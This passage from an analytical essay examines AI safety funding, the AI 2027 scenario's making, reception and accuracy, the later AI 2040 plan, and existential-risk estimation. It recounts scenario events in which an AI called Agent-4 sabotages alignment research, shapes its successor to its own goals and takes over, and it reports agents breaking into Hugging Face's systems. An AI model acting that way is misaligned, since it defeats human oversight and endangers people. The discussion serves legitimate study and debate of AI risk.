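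In 2016 he used a 10 percent probability that transformative AI would arrive. That is not tiny, but a grant changes the risk of extinction by much less. Suppose the AI would have a 5 percent chance of causing extinction, and a $10 million grant would remove one ten-thousandth of that danger. The 5 percent and the ten-thousandth are invented figures. The grant would lower the risk by 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.0001, or one in 2 million, which would save an expected 4,000 of the people now alive. That is twice as many as the nets would save. If the grant removed only one hundred-thousandth of the danger, the nets would save five times as many people. The choice therefore depends on how much of the danger a grant removes, which nobody has measured.

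The calculation also cannot explain why AI should get more money than other existential risks, since it would favour research on engineered pathogens just as strongly if they were equally likely to cause extinction. To prefer AI, a donor has to believe that it is more likely to end humanity, that fewer people are working on it or that work on it would help more. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) that it knew of no reliable estimates of how large these risks were overall. Without such estimates, donors used threat models and scenarios to judge whether the steps to a catastrophe sounded plausible.

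### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy soon became the main funder of work on extreme AI risks. According to Campos and Schiff, it had granted $330 million for this work by 2023, including $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* has the most recent totals.

Jaan Tallinn gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began making grants in 2019. The grants listed in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* total about $2 million for 2019, $19 million for 2021 and $42 million for 2023. The 2025 total comes from the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, and the plan for 2026 comes from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of donors that its compiler keeps up to date.

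| Funder and cause | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, all causes | $24 million | $34 million | $20–40 million planned |

Coefficient Giving's AI figures cover technical safety research, security and work to bring more people into the field. In both 2024 and 2025 it committed between five and six times as much to AI as to biosecurity. Both sums roughly doubled from 2024 to 2025, so the growth in AI funding did not come from a cut in biosecurity. Fear of AI may even have helped biosecurity funding, since AI could make it easier to design a virus, as in RAND's Viral Uplift game.

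Nuclear war has attracted much less existential risk funding than AI. Open Philanthropy had looked briefly into nuclear weapons by 2014, along with asteroids, volcanoes and several other dangers. But in 2025 its website listed catastrophic risk programmes only for AI, biosecurity, forecasting and general support for the field, and none for nuclear war.

Tallinn's fund is even more focused on AI. The Effective Altruism Forum post *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts the 89 organisations in the 2025 round by what they do. About $29.4 million (86 percent) went to AI, $2.6 million to biosecurity and only $160,000 to other global catastrophic risks. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which plans how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear winter, got $30,000. The post's author remembers a broader spread in earlier years, with more for nuclear risk and general resilience,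 but did not count those years as carefully.

Other donors have also begun funding AI safety. The *AI safety funder bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants for 2025 at about $400 million, using a somewhat different count, and those of Longview Philanthropy, the next largest funder, at $60 million. Its forecast for 2026 is $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

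### Rankings and pictures of the future

Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) argue in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* that a combination of rankings and shared pictures of the future made such uncertain work look like a good use of charity. They compared three causes that effective altruists support: tropical diseases, meat grown from animal cells, and AI safety. The part on AI draws on 61 interviews, most of them from 2016 to 2021, with people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism.

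Measuring and ranking causes, or "philanthropic metric work", involves more judgment than the finished rankings suggest. Specialists in global health, for example, call certain tropical diseases neglected in contrast with malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS, which attract more money. Max Dalton, who later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, counted all these diseases as neglected because even the three that attract more money were underfunded. Similarly, AI risk research looks tiny if donors count only the people who worry about a takeover, and much larger if they count everyone trying to make AI systems reliable.

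Scholars call a shared picture of a future technology, and of the good or bad society that goes with it, a sociotechnical imaginary. In the one around cultured meat, people eat as much meat as they like without killing animals or changing their moral views. An imaginary is broader than a scenario, which describes one course of events that readers can treat as a mere possibility. People who share an imaginary act on it when they choose careers, found companies or give money.

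In the imaginary of AI, advanced AI could help humanity flourish for millions of years or end its history, and a small number of far-sighted people can affect which happens. Taillandier and colleagues argue that rankings and imaginaries together create philanthropic value. Through the imaginary, donors come to consider a vast number of future people, and a ranking that counts those people favors AI safety over malaria nets. A former fellow of the Future of Humanity Institute told them that the change had happened roughly this way. At first effective altruists could rank health charities by the cost of saving a life, but once they included astronomical numbers of future people, malaria and deworming looked less effective.

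The interviewees were aware of this. One donor who still gave mostly to malaria charities described big expected values as "kind of like magic numbers". A graduate student had rejected the case for AI safety because it clashed with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about the moral value of future people, not because of anything he learned about AI. A computer science professor said that a better person might work on AI safety, but that he would lose his funding if he did.

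These interviews are good evidence of how people in the movement justify their choices but weaker evidence of what caused the grants, since few of the people quoted controlled much money and most of the interviews predate ChatGPT. The paper also concludes that effective altruists relied mainly on entrepreneurial intuition to judge how urgent AI safety was. That seems too strong for Open Philanthropy, which published its probabilities and sought out critics. But those probabilities were themselves one man's judgment, so Open Philanthropy's approach was closer to intuition than it appears.

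Tallinn's fund turns its expert advisers' judgments into numbers. For every applicant, each adviser enters a curve estimating how much good each additional dollar would do. An adviser might rate the first $100,000 for a small charity very highly and the next $100,000 half as highly. Tallinn enters similar curves for how far he wants to defer to each adviser, a program simulates the resulting grants, and he can adjust the amounts at the end. This procedure makes disagreements visible and keeps one enthusiast from deciding everything, but the curves can be no more accurate than the beliefs behind them.

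### Donors, friends and rivals

Campos and Schiff focus more on the people involved. In their account, LessWrong readers prized explicit calculation and were willing to accept strange conclusions. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute wrote most of the influential early articles, so later researchers inherited their concepts and worries, and critics have called the result a near-monoculture.

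The community is also unusually close to the industry it worries about. Campos and Schiff compare this to environmental activists being close friends with oil executives. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers. It also disclosed that both shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. Ties like these may discourage funders from paying for work that the companies would regard as hostile.

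People in the field still argue about that grant. Some say it helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up the technology they fear. Others reply that OpenAI would have found $30 million elsewhere, and that the money bought some influence over its approach to safety. Campos and Schiff use the dispute to show how little feedback these donors get. An environmental charity can measure the carbon dioxide in the air or count the species in a forest, but a donor trying to prevent an AI takeover can only compare a grant's results with a view of how the future is likely to go. Two donors who picture different futures will therefore judge the same grant differently.

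### Which explanation fits the dates?

There are at least four explanations for the funding: stories about AI takeover, the expected value argument based on vast stakes, personal ties and real progress in AI. The first two seem incomplete, because Karnofsky had heard both by the end of the 2000s but for years recommended no grant.

Personal ties explain somewhat more. In the years before 2016, Karnofsky came to trust the effective altruists he knew and decided that their enthusiasm for a cause predicted fairly well whether he would like it after investigating. Daniel Dewey, whom he hired to survey the field, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute. Karnofsky listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. But he had known people from this community since 2007 and had still been one of MIRI's best-known critics, so personal ties alone cannot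 explain the funding.

Progress in AI fits the dates better. By 2015 researchers were excited about deep learning, in which networks learn from large amounts of data, and reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards. Both weakened his old objection, because reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and both techniques made it hard to see why a system acted as it did. Coefficient Giving also lists AI progress first among its reasons for moving faster in 2026, citing coding agents, AI companies' revenue and its own staff's use of the technology.

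Even so, AI progress does not account for all of the recent growth in AI safety funding. Some of it reflects Coefficient Giving's decision to give away more money overall. Its total giving rose by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It is also spending more on global health and farm animals, and it wants its grantees to be ready for a wave of new donors.

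A donor impressed by deep learning in 2016 still had to decide which of its effects to worry about, and could have paid to retrain lorry drivers or to study biased algorithms. Karnofsky considered job losses but gave them lower priority because he expected them to come gradually and to be less extreme and less neglected than accidents or misuse. The takeover scenarios probably mattered most in this choice between problems. By describing what could go wrong if AI became powerful, they determined which problems looked big enough for him to fund, though they did not convince him that it would become powerful.

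Every foundation could read about the same advances in AI, yet in 2016 Karnofsky knew of no other private funder as large as Musk. The donors who acted first already knew the people warning about AI takeover and accepted that a small chance of an enormous loss deserved attention. Without AI progress, these donors would probably have kept funding AI safety on a small scale. The progress would probably still have attracted charitable funding without the takeover stories and personal ties, but later, and with less of it going to research on AI takeover.

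### Funders who pay for scenarios

Funders who already believe in AI risk also pay people to develop scenarios. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he would like more institutions to consider different scenarios for transformative AI, work out how governments and companies should react, and look for signs that a given scenario was becoming more likely. He also saw a risk that people funded to think and talk about the misuse of AI would have a reason to attract as much attention as possible, which could lead to bad regulation.

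Some of the same donors now pay for AI games. RAND says it paid for the 26 games in one of its Infinite Potential reports from its own operating income and gifts from supporters, including Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures (the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna), Longview and Founders Pledge. In 2025 Tallinn's advisers recommended $2.04 million for the AI Futures Project, which had published AI 2027 that year, and $1.02 million for another RAND centre, which works on technology and security policy. They also recommended $750,000 for Metaculus, a forecasting website.

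RAND states that its donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations, and that it started the research itself. Nothing in the reports contradicts this. Players of Two Moonshots disagreed about whether to race China or make a deal with it, so the game did not give a sponsor one particular answer.

But a donor can affect research without changing its findings, and without anyone being dishonest. A foundation that already worries about AI will tend to pay for games about AI, so officials rehearse a robot insurgency when they might have rehearsed a nuclear crisis. Researchers who think the danger is exaggerated are less likely to apply for funding. Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute told Open Philanthropy in 2013 that published estimates of existential risk have a similar bias, because people who believe the risks are large are more likely to write about them.

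Advisers and applicants also overlap. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who led MIRI, were among the twelve advisers in Tallinn's 2025 round, and MIRI received a recommendation of $1.6 million. But their six-person group recommended only $46,000 of this, and almost all of the rest came from a separate three-person group. The overlap still shows how few people there are to ask for advice. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have criticised the field's reliance on a handful of donors on broader grounds.

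The funding therefore gives little reason to dismiss what RAND's players said about gaps in the government's plans, but it gives more reason not to count the games as separate evidence that the danger is large. If a foundation that worries about AI pays for ten scenarios about it and then notices many respected institutions writing about AI takeover, it has learned very little. Karnofsky changed his mind in 2014 partly because people outside his circle, including Russell, took the problem seriously. Such attention becomes weaker evidence as more of the experts depend on the same few donors.

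Donors can reduce this problem by also paying for work that could prove them wrong. Coefficient Giving has renewed its support for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years. Epoch's measurements should show if AI stops improving, which a scripted game cannot do.

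## What did the AI 2027 scenario change?

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes people before the end of 2027. Jaan Tallinn's advisers recommended the group for funding that year. The vice president of the United States said he had read AI 2027, and its lead author has since testified to the Senate. There is plenty of evidence that people noticed the scenario and a little that it changed what they believed, but no known law or public budget resulted from it.

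Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) offered their scenario forecast, *AI 2027*, as their best guess and said their goal was predictive accuracy. They invited readers to check the forecast, offered prizes for better scenarios and took bets. The Centre for Future Generations, by contrast, declined to give its scenarios probabilities, so it is hard to say what would count against them.

### OpenBrain and its agents

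AI 2027 opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants that order burritos and fill in spreadsheets. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads its rivals by three to nine months and builds the world's largest data centres. It trains a model called Agent-1 with 200 times the computation used for GPT-4. By early 2026, AI has made progress in AI software 50 percent faster. A year later, AI systems can do almost all of the coding, and China steals the leading model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

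During 2027 the AI systems improve themselves, and each improvement makes them better at making the next. By December they are far better than the best people at every intellectual task, but their goals have drifted from the ones OpenBrain intended. Staff notice signs that a model called Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research, and someone quits and leaks a memo about it to the *New York Times*. With China only a few months behind, a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down.

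In the race ending, the committee votes to carry on. Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4's goals, governments hand more decisions over to AI, and robots build factories that make more robots. The United States and China agree to run a single AI that combines the aims of both countries' systems, unaware that neither system shares human aims. In 2030 the combined AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain takes a few months to switch to a safer design, which works.

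AI 2027's authors considered the race ending more likely than the slowdown ending. One of them, Eli Lifland, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that they wrote a second ending partly to show what success might look like and partly because a single ending would have made them seem too sure of themselves. They had tried for some time to write a happy ending in which alignment took longer than a few months, but could not make the international politics realistic, so the slowdown ending depends on a good deal of luck.

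### Forwards, then again from the start

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had the overall idea. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, and Lifland thinks this contributed a great deal to the story's success.

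Lifland told AXRP that a scenario written by choosing the most likely next step every time will probably be calmer than the real future. If some wild event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome for the month will never include one, even though the chance of at least one within two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 percent. Lifland suspects that the team should have included more surprises, though critics could have mocked any particular one.

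The AI 2027 team also published research supplements on computing power, security, the goals AI systems might acquire, when AI would automate coding, and how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. These supplements had very different roles. The team finished much of the work on computing power early and put the numbers directly into the story. For the AI's goals, they listed several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely, in which AI systems come to value power and other things useful for almost any purpose for their own sake. Lifland remembers giving that hypothesis a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

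The story's 2027 date was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the project began. The forecast of when AI would automate coding came after the plot and changed it very little, because moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting most of the story. Readers who saw the charts could easily have assumed that a statistical model had produced the date, but the authors mostly used the model to explain a judgment they had already made.

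People had some reason to trust Kokotajlo's judgment. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a shorter story about the following five years. It anticipated models that reason step by step in words, the use of more computation to answer harder questions, sweeping American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. The journalist Kevin Roose wrote in 2025 that a number of its predictions had proved prescient, as quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*.

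The authors concede that the essay also got many things wrong. It is a single success, and the public hears far more about forecasters who did well than about those who wrote similar essays and failed. Still, Kokotajlo predicted specific developments that few people were discussing in 2021, which is hard to do by luck. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet $800 against $100 that AI 2027 would not turn out as accurate as the earlier essay. The bet settles in 2028.

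### The most likely year and the median year

When AI 2027 came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to take over all or nearly all human work, but they did not think this would probably happen by the end of that year. A forecaster might give superhuman AI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 45 percent later or never. The most likely year is then 2027, but there is a 70 percent chance that superhuman AI will not have arrived by the end of it. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50 percent, falls in the middle of 2029.

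The two dates differ because many events could delay AI. The AI 2027 team gave an example in reply to a reader who had written a version of the story with a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and mass protests. If each has a 30 percent chance, a story made up of likely events would leave out all three. But if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent, and any of them could delay AI by years.

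In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Many readers never learned that these medians were later than 2027. The *New York Times* ran Douthat's (2025) interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Lifland told AXRP that the title AI 2027 had made people focus on the date more than the team expected, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the authors' median.

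The authors were partly to blame. They had stated their uncertainty several times, but they put the year in the title and did not display their median forecasts prominently. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, they added a note to the foreword about the difference between the two.

### From the website to the Senate

*AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the AI Futures Project's roundup, reports that almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the story with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A website visit is weak evidence that someone read the 50-page story to the end. Team members also gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI, and Kokotajlo appeared on the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show. Lifland had put the chance of a reaction this large at only about 10 percent.

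The scenario reached many more people in July 2025, when 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within effective altruism, retold it in a half-hour film that has had millions of views on YouTube. Open Philanthropy had long been the charity's largest funder. In this case, money from donors who already worried about AI helped a scenario spread, but it is harder to show that a scenario changed where the money went.

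Vice President JD Vance is the most powerful person known to have read AI 2027. He told Ross Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," in The New York Times' *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), released six days after Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

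The rest of his answer does not suggest that the story had persuaded him. He expected AI to change jobs fairly slowly, and cited bank tellers, who are more numerous today than when cash machines arrived. He said he worried about teenagers who prefer chatbots to people, the collapse of cybersecurity, and AI-enabled attacks on communications. He also hoped Pope Leo XIV would provide moral leadership on AI, because he thought the American government was not equipped to.

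Readers have disagreed about what this exchange shows. The critic SE Gyges argued in *se gyges response to ai 2027* that people were taking the story as a warning about competition with China rather than about unsafe AI, and cited Vance as an example. A reader could reasonably draw that lesson, since China's theft of the weights is the main reason slowing down is so hard in the plot. But American officials had worried about Chinese technology for more than a decade before AI 2027. Vance would probably have mentioned China anyway, though he notably did not rule out a pause. Without a record of what he thought in March 2025, nobody can tell whether the story changed his mind.

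The same problem affects the evidence on other readers. Lifland believes that many people came to think AI could arrive soon, and that people who entered AI safety because of the story have a clearer threat model than those who came by other routes. He is well placed to notice this, but he mostly hears from people who cared enough to get in touch. No one seems to have polled people before and after *AI 2027*, as researchers did for *The Day After*. The authors did predict that only 4 percent of Americans will name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 poll, which anyone can check.

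On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to automate their own research, and put the chance that they would succeed by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent (Kokotajlo, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026). Five days later, he called for more transparency and slower development at a New York City Council hearing (RTTNews, *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing*, 2026).

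AI 2027 probably made Kokotajlo a more obvious witness, but he had been known since 2024 for leaving OpenAI, risking shares worth about $2 million and signing an open letter on the right to warn the public. A more immediate cause of the Senate hearing was an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, the incident loomed over the hearing, titled "Rogue AI". Kokotajlo cited it in his testimony, telling the senators that about a thousand agents had taken part in the attack and that companies that automated their research would have swarms hundreds of times larger.

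Lawmakers also had reasons to act that did not depend on AI 2027. In September 2026, senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on an AI safety bill. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that warnings from a researcher resigning from Anthropic had jolted some lawmakers. Some of them may also have read AI 2027, and it may have made such warnings easier to believe. But senators would have had the same reasons to act that autumn without it, much as Congress would have spent more on biodefence after the anthrax letters without Dark Winter.

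The clearest link between the scenario and funding is the grant that Tallinn's advisers recommended for the AI Futures Project. Tallinn had funded work on AI risk for years, so the grant probably shows that he liked the group's work, not that the scenario had persuaded him of the danger. AI safety funding grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, but so did the abilities of AI systems, so the growth is weak evidence that the scenario influenced donors.

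### How accurate has it been?

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's authors, compared its predictions for 2025 with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that the things they could measure had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and judged most of the other predictions to be on track. With more data, they later raised the figure to about 75 percent as of July, and an August re-evaluation put it at 70 to 90 percent.

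The predictions behind the average varied widely in accuracy. AI 2027 predicted that AI systems would improve from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best actual score was 74.5 percent, so the systems made less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue exceeded the prediction, reaching an annual rate of about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

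AI 2027's accuracy on what may be the most important measure depends on which of its authors' curves is used for comparison. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of coding tasks that these systems can complete, judged by how long the tasks take skilled people. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' original model that matched the story's pace, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on a graph they had shared, which contained an error.

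The authors graded their own work, but they do not seem to have been generous. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised their February score to 75 percent, and they explained why they preferred the lower figure. The more serious limitation is that the predictions for 2025 were easier to get right than the later ones. A forecast made in April 2025 could be roughly right about OpenAI's revenue in December and still be completely wrong about whether AI systems would hide their aims or take control of governments.

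The 65 percent figure also gives a rough new date for the rise from automated coding to superintelligence. In the story, this rise fills 2027, beginning 21 months after publication and ending after 33. At 65 percent of that pace, it would begin after about 32 months and end after about 51, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they adjusted the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

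### Later, then earlier

By November 2025 Kokotajlo was saying that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now expected AGI around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. At the end of December the group released a new model of AI progress with later dates. The *Guardian* reported this as "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the *Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* ran similar stories.

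The AI Futures Project replied in January 2026 that the reports contained substantial errors. Journalists had compared the year previously given as most likely with the new medians, which made the delay look longer, and had attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the beginning of 2035. These were still large changes for nine months. Readers who remembered only the year in the title could understandably think the forecast had failed, although 2027 had not yet begun.

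In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved their forecasts back toward earlier dates in April because coding agents were improving faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo now estimated that the length of tasks AI could handle was doubling every four months rather than every 5.5, which meant it would grow eightfold in a year rather than about 4.5-fold.

The table shows each author's median forecast for what they call an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. The forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows.

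| Forecaster | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 |

The August figures come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which also describes a simpler way to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. This method assumes that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate, where u is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo put u at 2 and the doubling time at five months, and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to u = 20. For u − 1 to rise from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months, which points to May 2028.

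Readers can recompute the date with different inputs. METR measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join its study. If u is 1.2 today, u − 1 must double 6.6 times for u to reach 20, which moves the date to May 2029. A tenfold difference in today's u − 1 would move the date by about 17 months, and a doubling time of ten months instead of five would move the original date by 21 months.

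By August 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding was less than a year later than the date in the story. The January headlines were badly out of date within eight months, but the forecasts had also moved by two years in each direction since the story came out. Policymakers can learn from them that AI might automate coding very soon, but should not plan around a particular year.

### Is it fiction presented as science?

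Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long been sceptical of predictions that AGI is near, called AI 2027 a work of fiction, not science. He has a point about its presentation, because the charts that change as the story advances, the links to research supplements and the page of credentials can easily lead readers to assume that research supports each event in the plot equally well. The team had a fairly detailed basis for its estimates of computing power and a contested model for the timing, but it relied mostly on discussion and wargames to predict what governments and AI systems would do.

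AI 2027 differs from ordinary fiction in that its authors offered to bet on its predictions and later graded them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, recommended reading it because it could help people notice important questions, while adding that nobody has a crystal ball. His reason for recommending it is easier to defend than the claim that the story shows what will happen.

A more technical criticism was that one version of the model of when AI would automate coding depended too little on how capable AI already was. This version assumed that the length of tasks AI could do would double faster and faster. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Then infinitely many doublings take only 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months. If an Automated Coder is 15 doublings away, it arrives after about 40 months. If today's AI can only do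 tasks a thousandth as long, so that the goal is 25 doublings away, it arrives after about 46. With a constant doubling time of five months, the same difference would delay it by 50 months instead of six or seven.

Peter Johnson, a reader, made this criticism soon after publication, saying that even a model starting from "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. The authors admitted that they had built the accelerating trend quickly and crudely, but thought it fitted recent progress, and said they had relied more on a second method. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a much longer critique of both methods. He objected that people were treating a rough model as rigorous research and basing life decisions on it.

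Lifland told AXRP that titotal had found real problems, and the team changed the model. They also admitted that a graph they had promoted did not show what their model typically predicted. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections, but he rejected titotal's broader argument that such work has little value. The corrections show that the published model was a poor reason to believe the 2027 date. But critics could find the errors only because the team had published its assumptions, which most people with opinions about AGI never do.

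Another dispute was about how quickly superintelligence would follow once AI automates coding. AI 2027 estimated that this would take human researchers alone about a hundred years, and AI researchers about one. The programmer Steve Newman pointed out that this works only if almost every part of the research speeds up. If just 5 percent of the work could not go any faster, the whole process could speed up at most 20 times, so the hundred years of work would still take at least five. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that AI systems better than the best human researchers could do every part of the work that people do. He thought the limit might instead be computing power for experiments, which very good researchers could use much more efficiently. Nobody has built such systems yet, so the disagreement remains open.

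A coherent plot can hide weak steps, because an explanation that makes a scene possible may satisfy readers even if the scene is unlikely. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, asked why Agent-4 lets people catch it and cut off its shared memory in the slowdown ending, when it should have foreseen this. Kokotajlo called this a good objection and said he had considered it before publication. He had kept the scene because he could think of several ways to explain it, for example that Agent-4 was brilliant at research but bad at office politics. He added that readers could treat the problem as a reason to doubt the slowdown ending.

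Human extinction, the most memorable event in the race ending, has the same weakness. Lifland thinks that if AI systems with the wrong goals took over, there is less than a 50 percent chance they would kill everyone, because keeping people alive would take very few of their resources. Several of his co-authors put the chance close to 50 percent when they wrote the story. By the conjunction rule, a takeover followed by extinction is less likely than a takeover with any outcome, but a reader who finishes the race ending has pictured only a takeover that ends in extinction.

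SE Gyges also suspected that Kokotajlo still held OpenAI's assumptions after leaving the company. The forecasters' own records partly support this. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was already 2029 in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI, so he did not learn to expect AGI soon from his colleagues there. But it fell to 2027 in the year he joined and remained 2027 until early 2025. He may have seen evidence that outsiders lacked, or been influenced by working among people who were trying to build AGI.

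### AI 2040: Plan A

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published another long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors. This one recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power over more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that the plan was meant to deal first with loss of control over AI, and then with concentrated power, a third world war, lost jobs and terrorists with biological weapons.

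The early part looks like an ordinary forecast. Congress passes a modest AI Transparency Act in 2027, and AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. The candidates argue about whether to race ahead or seek an agreement with China, and the authors leave open who wins. From then on, the authors assume that the government follows their recommendations. It makes a deal with China, and the slowdown delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

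The authors had insisted that AI 2027 was not a recommendation, although SE Gyges thought most people read it as one. Plan A is explicitly a recommendation. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) also describe it as a proposal in their summary of Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours that July, and note that he does not predict it will happen.

Critics graded AI 2027 against events, but doing the same with this story would miss the main question, which is whether the plan would work if governments tried it. If China and the United States never sign an agreement, that will disappoint the authors but won't show that the agreement would have failed. They wrote the plan as a story partly to test whether it would work, since many plans turn out to be unworkable once somebody describes how they would be carried out.

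Kokotajlo himself told Lawfare that he might have been wrong to write a story in which almost nothing important happens until the deal with China. Congress could find it easier to regulate American companies first, he said, and China might then be more willing to agree. Two days after that conversation, the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for regulating AI within the United States.

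Kokotajlo had also become more hopeful about Plan A. After it came out, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that the government should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this with other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed the petition. Kokotajlo did not claim that Plan A was responsible. The break-in at Hugging Face happened the same summer, which gave employees a reason to sign even if they had not read the plan.

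## Can probability estimates rank the risks instead?

AI 2027 describes one danger in detail but does not compare it with an engineered plague or a nuclear war. A donor dividing money among the three could ask experts for the probability of each, since percentages are easy to rank. In most recent estimates, AI is the most likely of the three to cause human extinction this century. But estimates for the same danger often differ by a factor of ten, and those for disease by a factor of more than a hundred, and nobody can yet tell which are most accurate.

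### Where the numbers come from

In a 2020 paper in the journal *Futures*, Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed ten methods of estimating existential risks, from one person's opinion to large scientific models. They thought no method was best for every purpose. Their main complaint was that researchers kept quoting numbers from careless uses of these methods when they could have had better estimates.

Surveys are among the easiest ways to get probability estimates. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed attendees at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. The median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5 percent from superintelligent AI and about 2 percent from pandemics. People still quote these figures, although the attendees were probably more worried about catastrophes than most people are.

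In a Delphi study, a method that RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, experts answer privately, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others, and the extra rounds let people correct misunderstandings, but the group can still agree on a wrong answer.

Researchers can also divide a catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities. Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy did this in 2021 for the danger that AI systems would seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Rose Hadshar lists his first four steps. He gave a 65 percent chance that people could build such systems affordably, and 80 percent that they would have strong incentives to. He gave 40 percent that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that looked attractive, and 65 percent that some of these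 would seek power in very damaging ways. He then gave 40 percent to their disempowering nearly everyone and 95 percent to this being an existential catastrophe:

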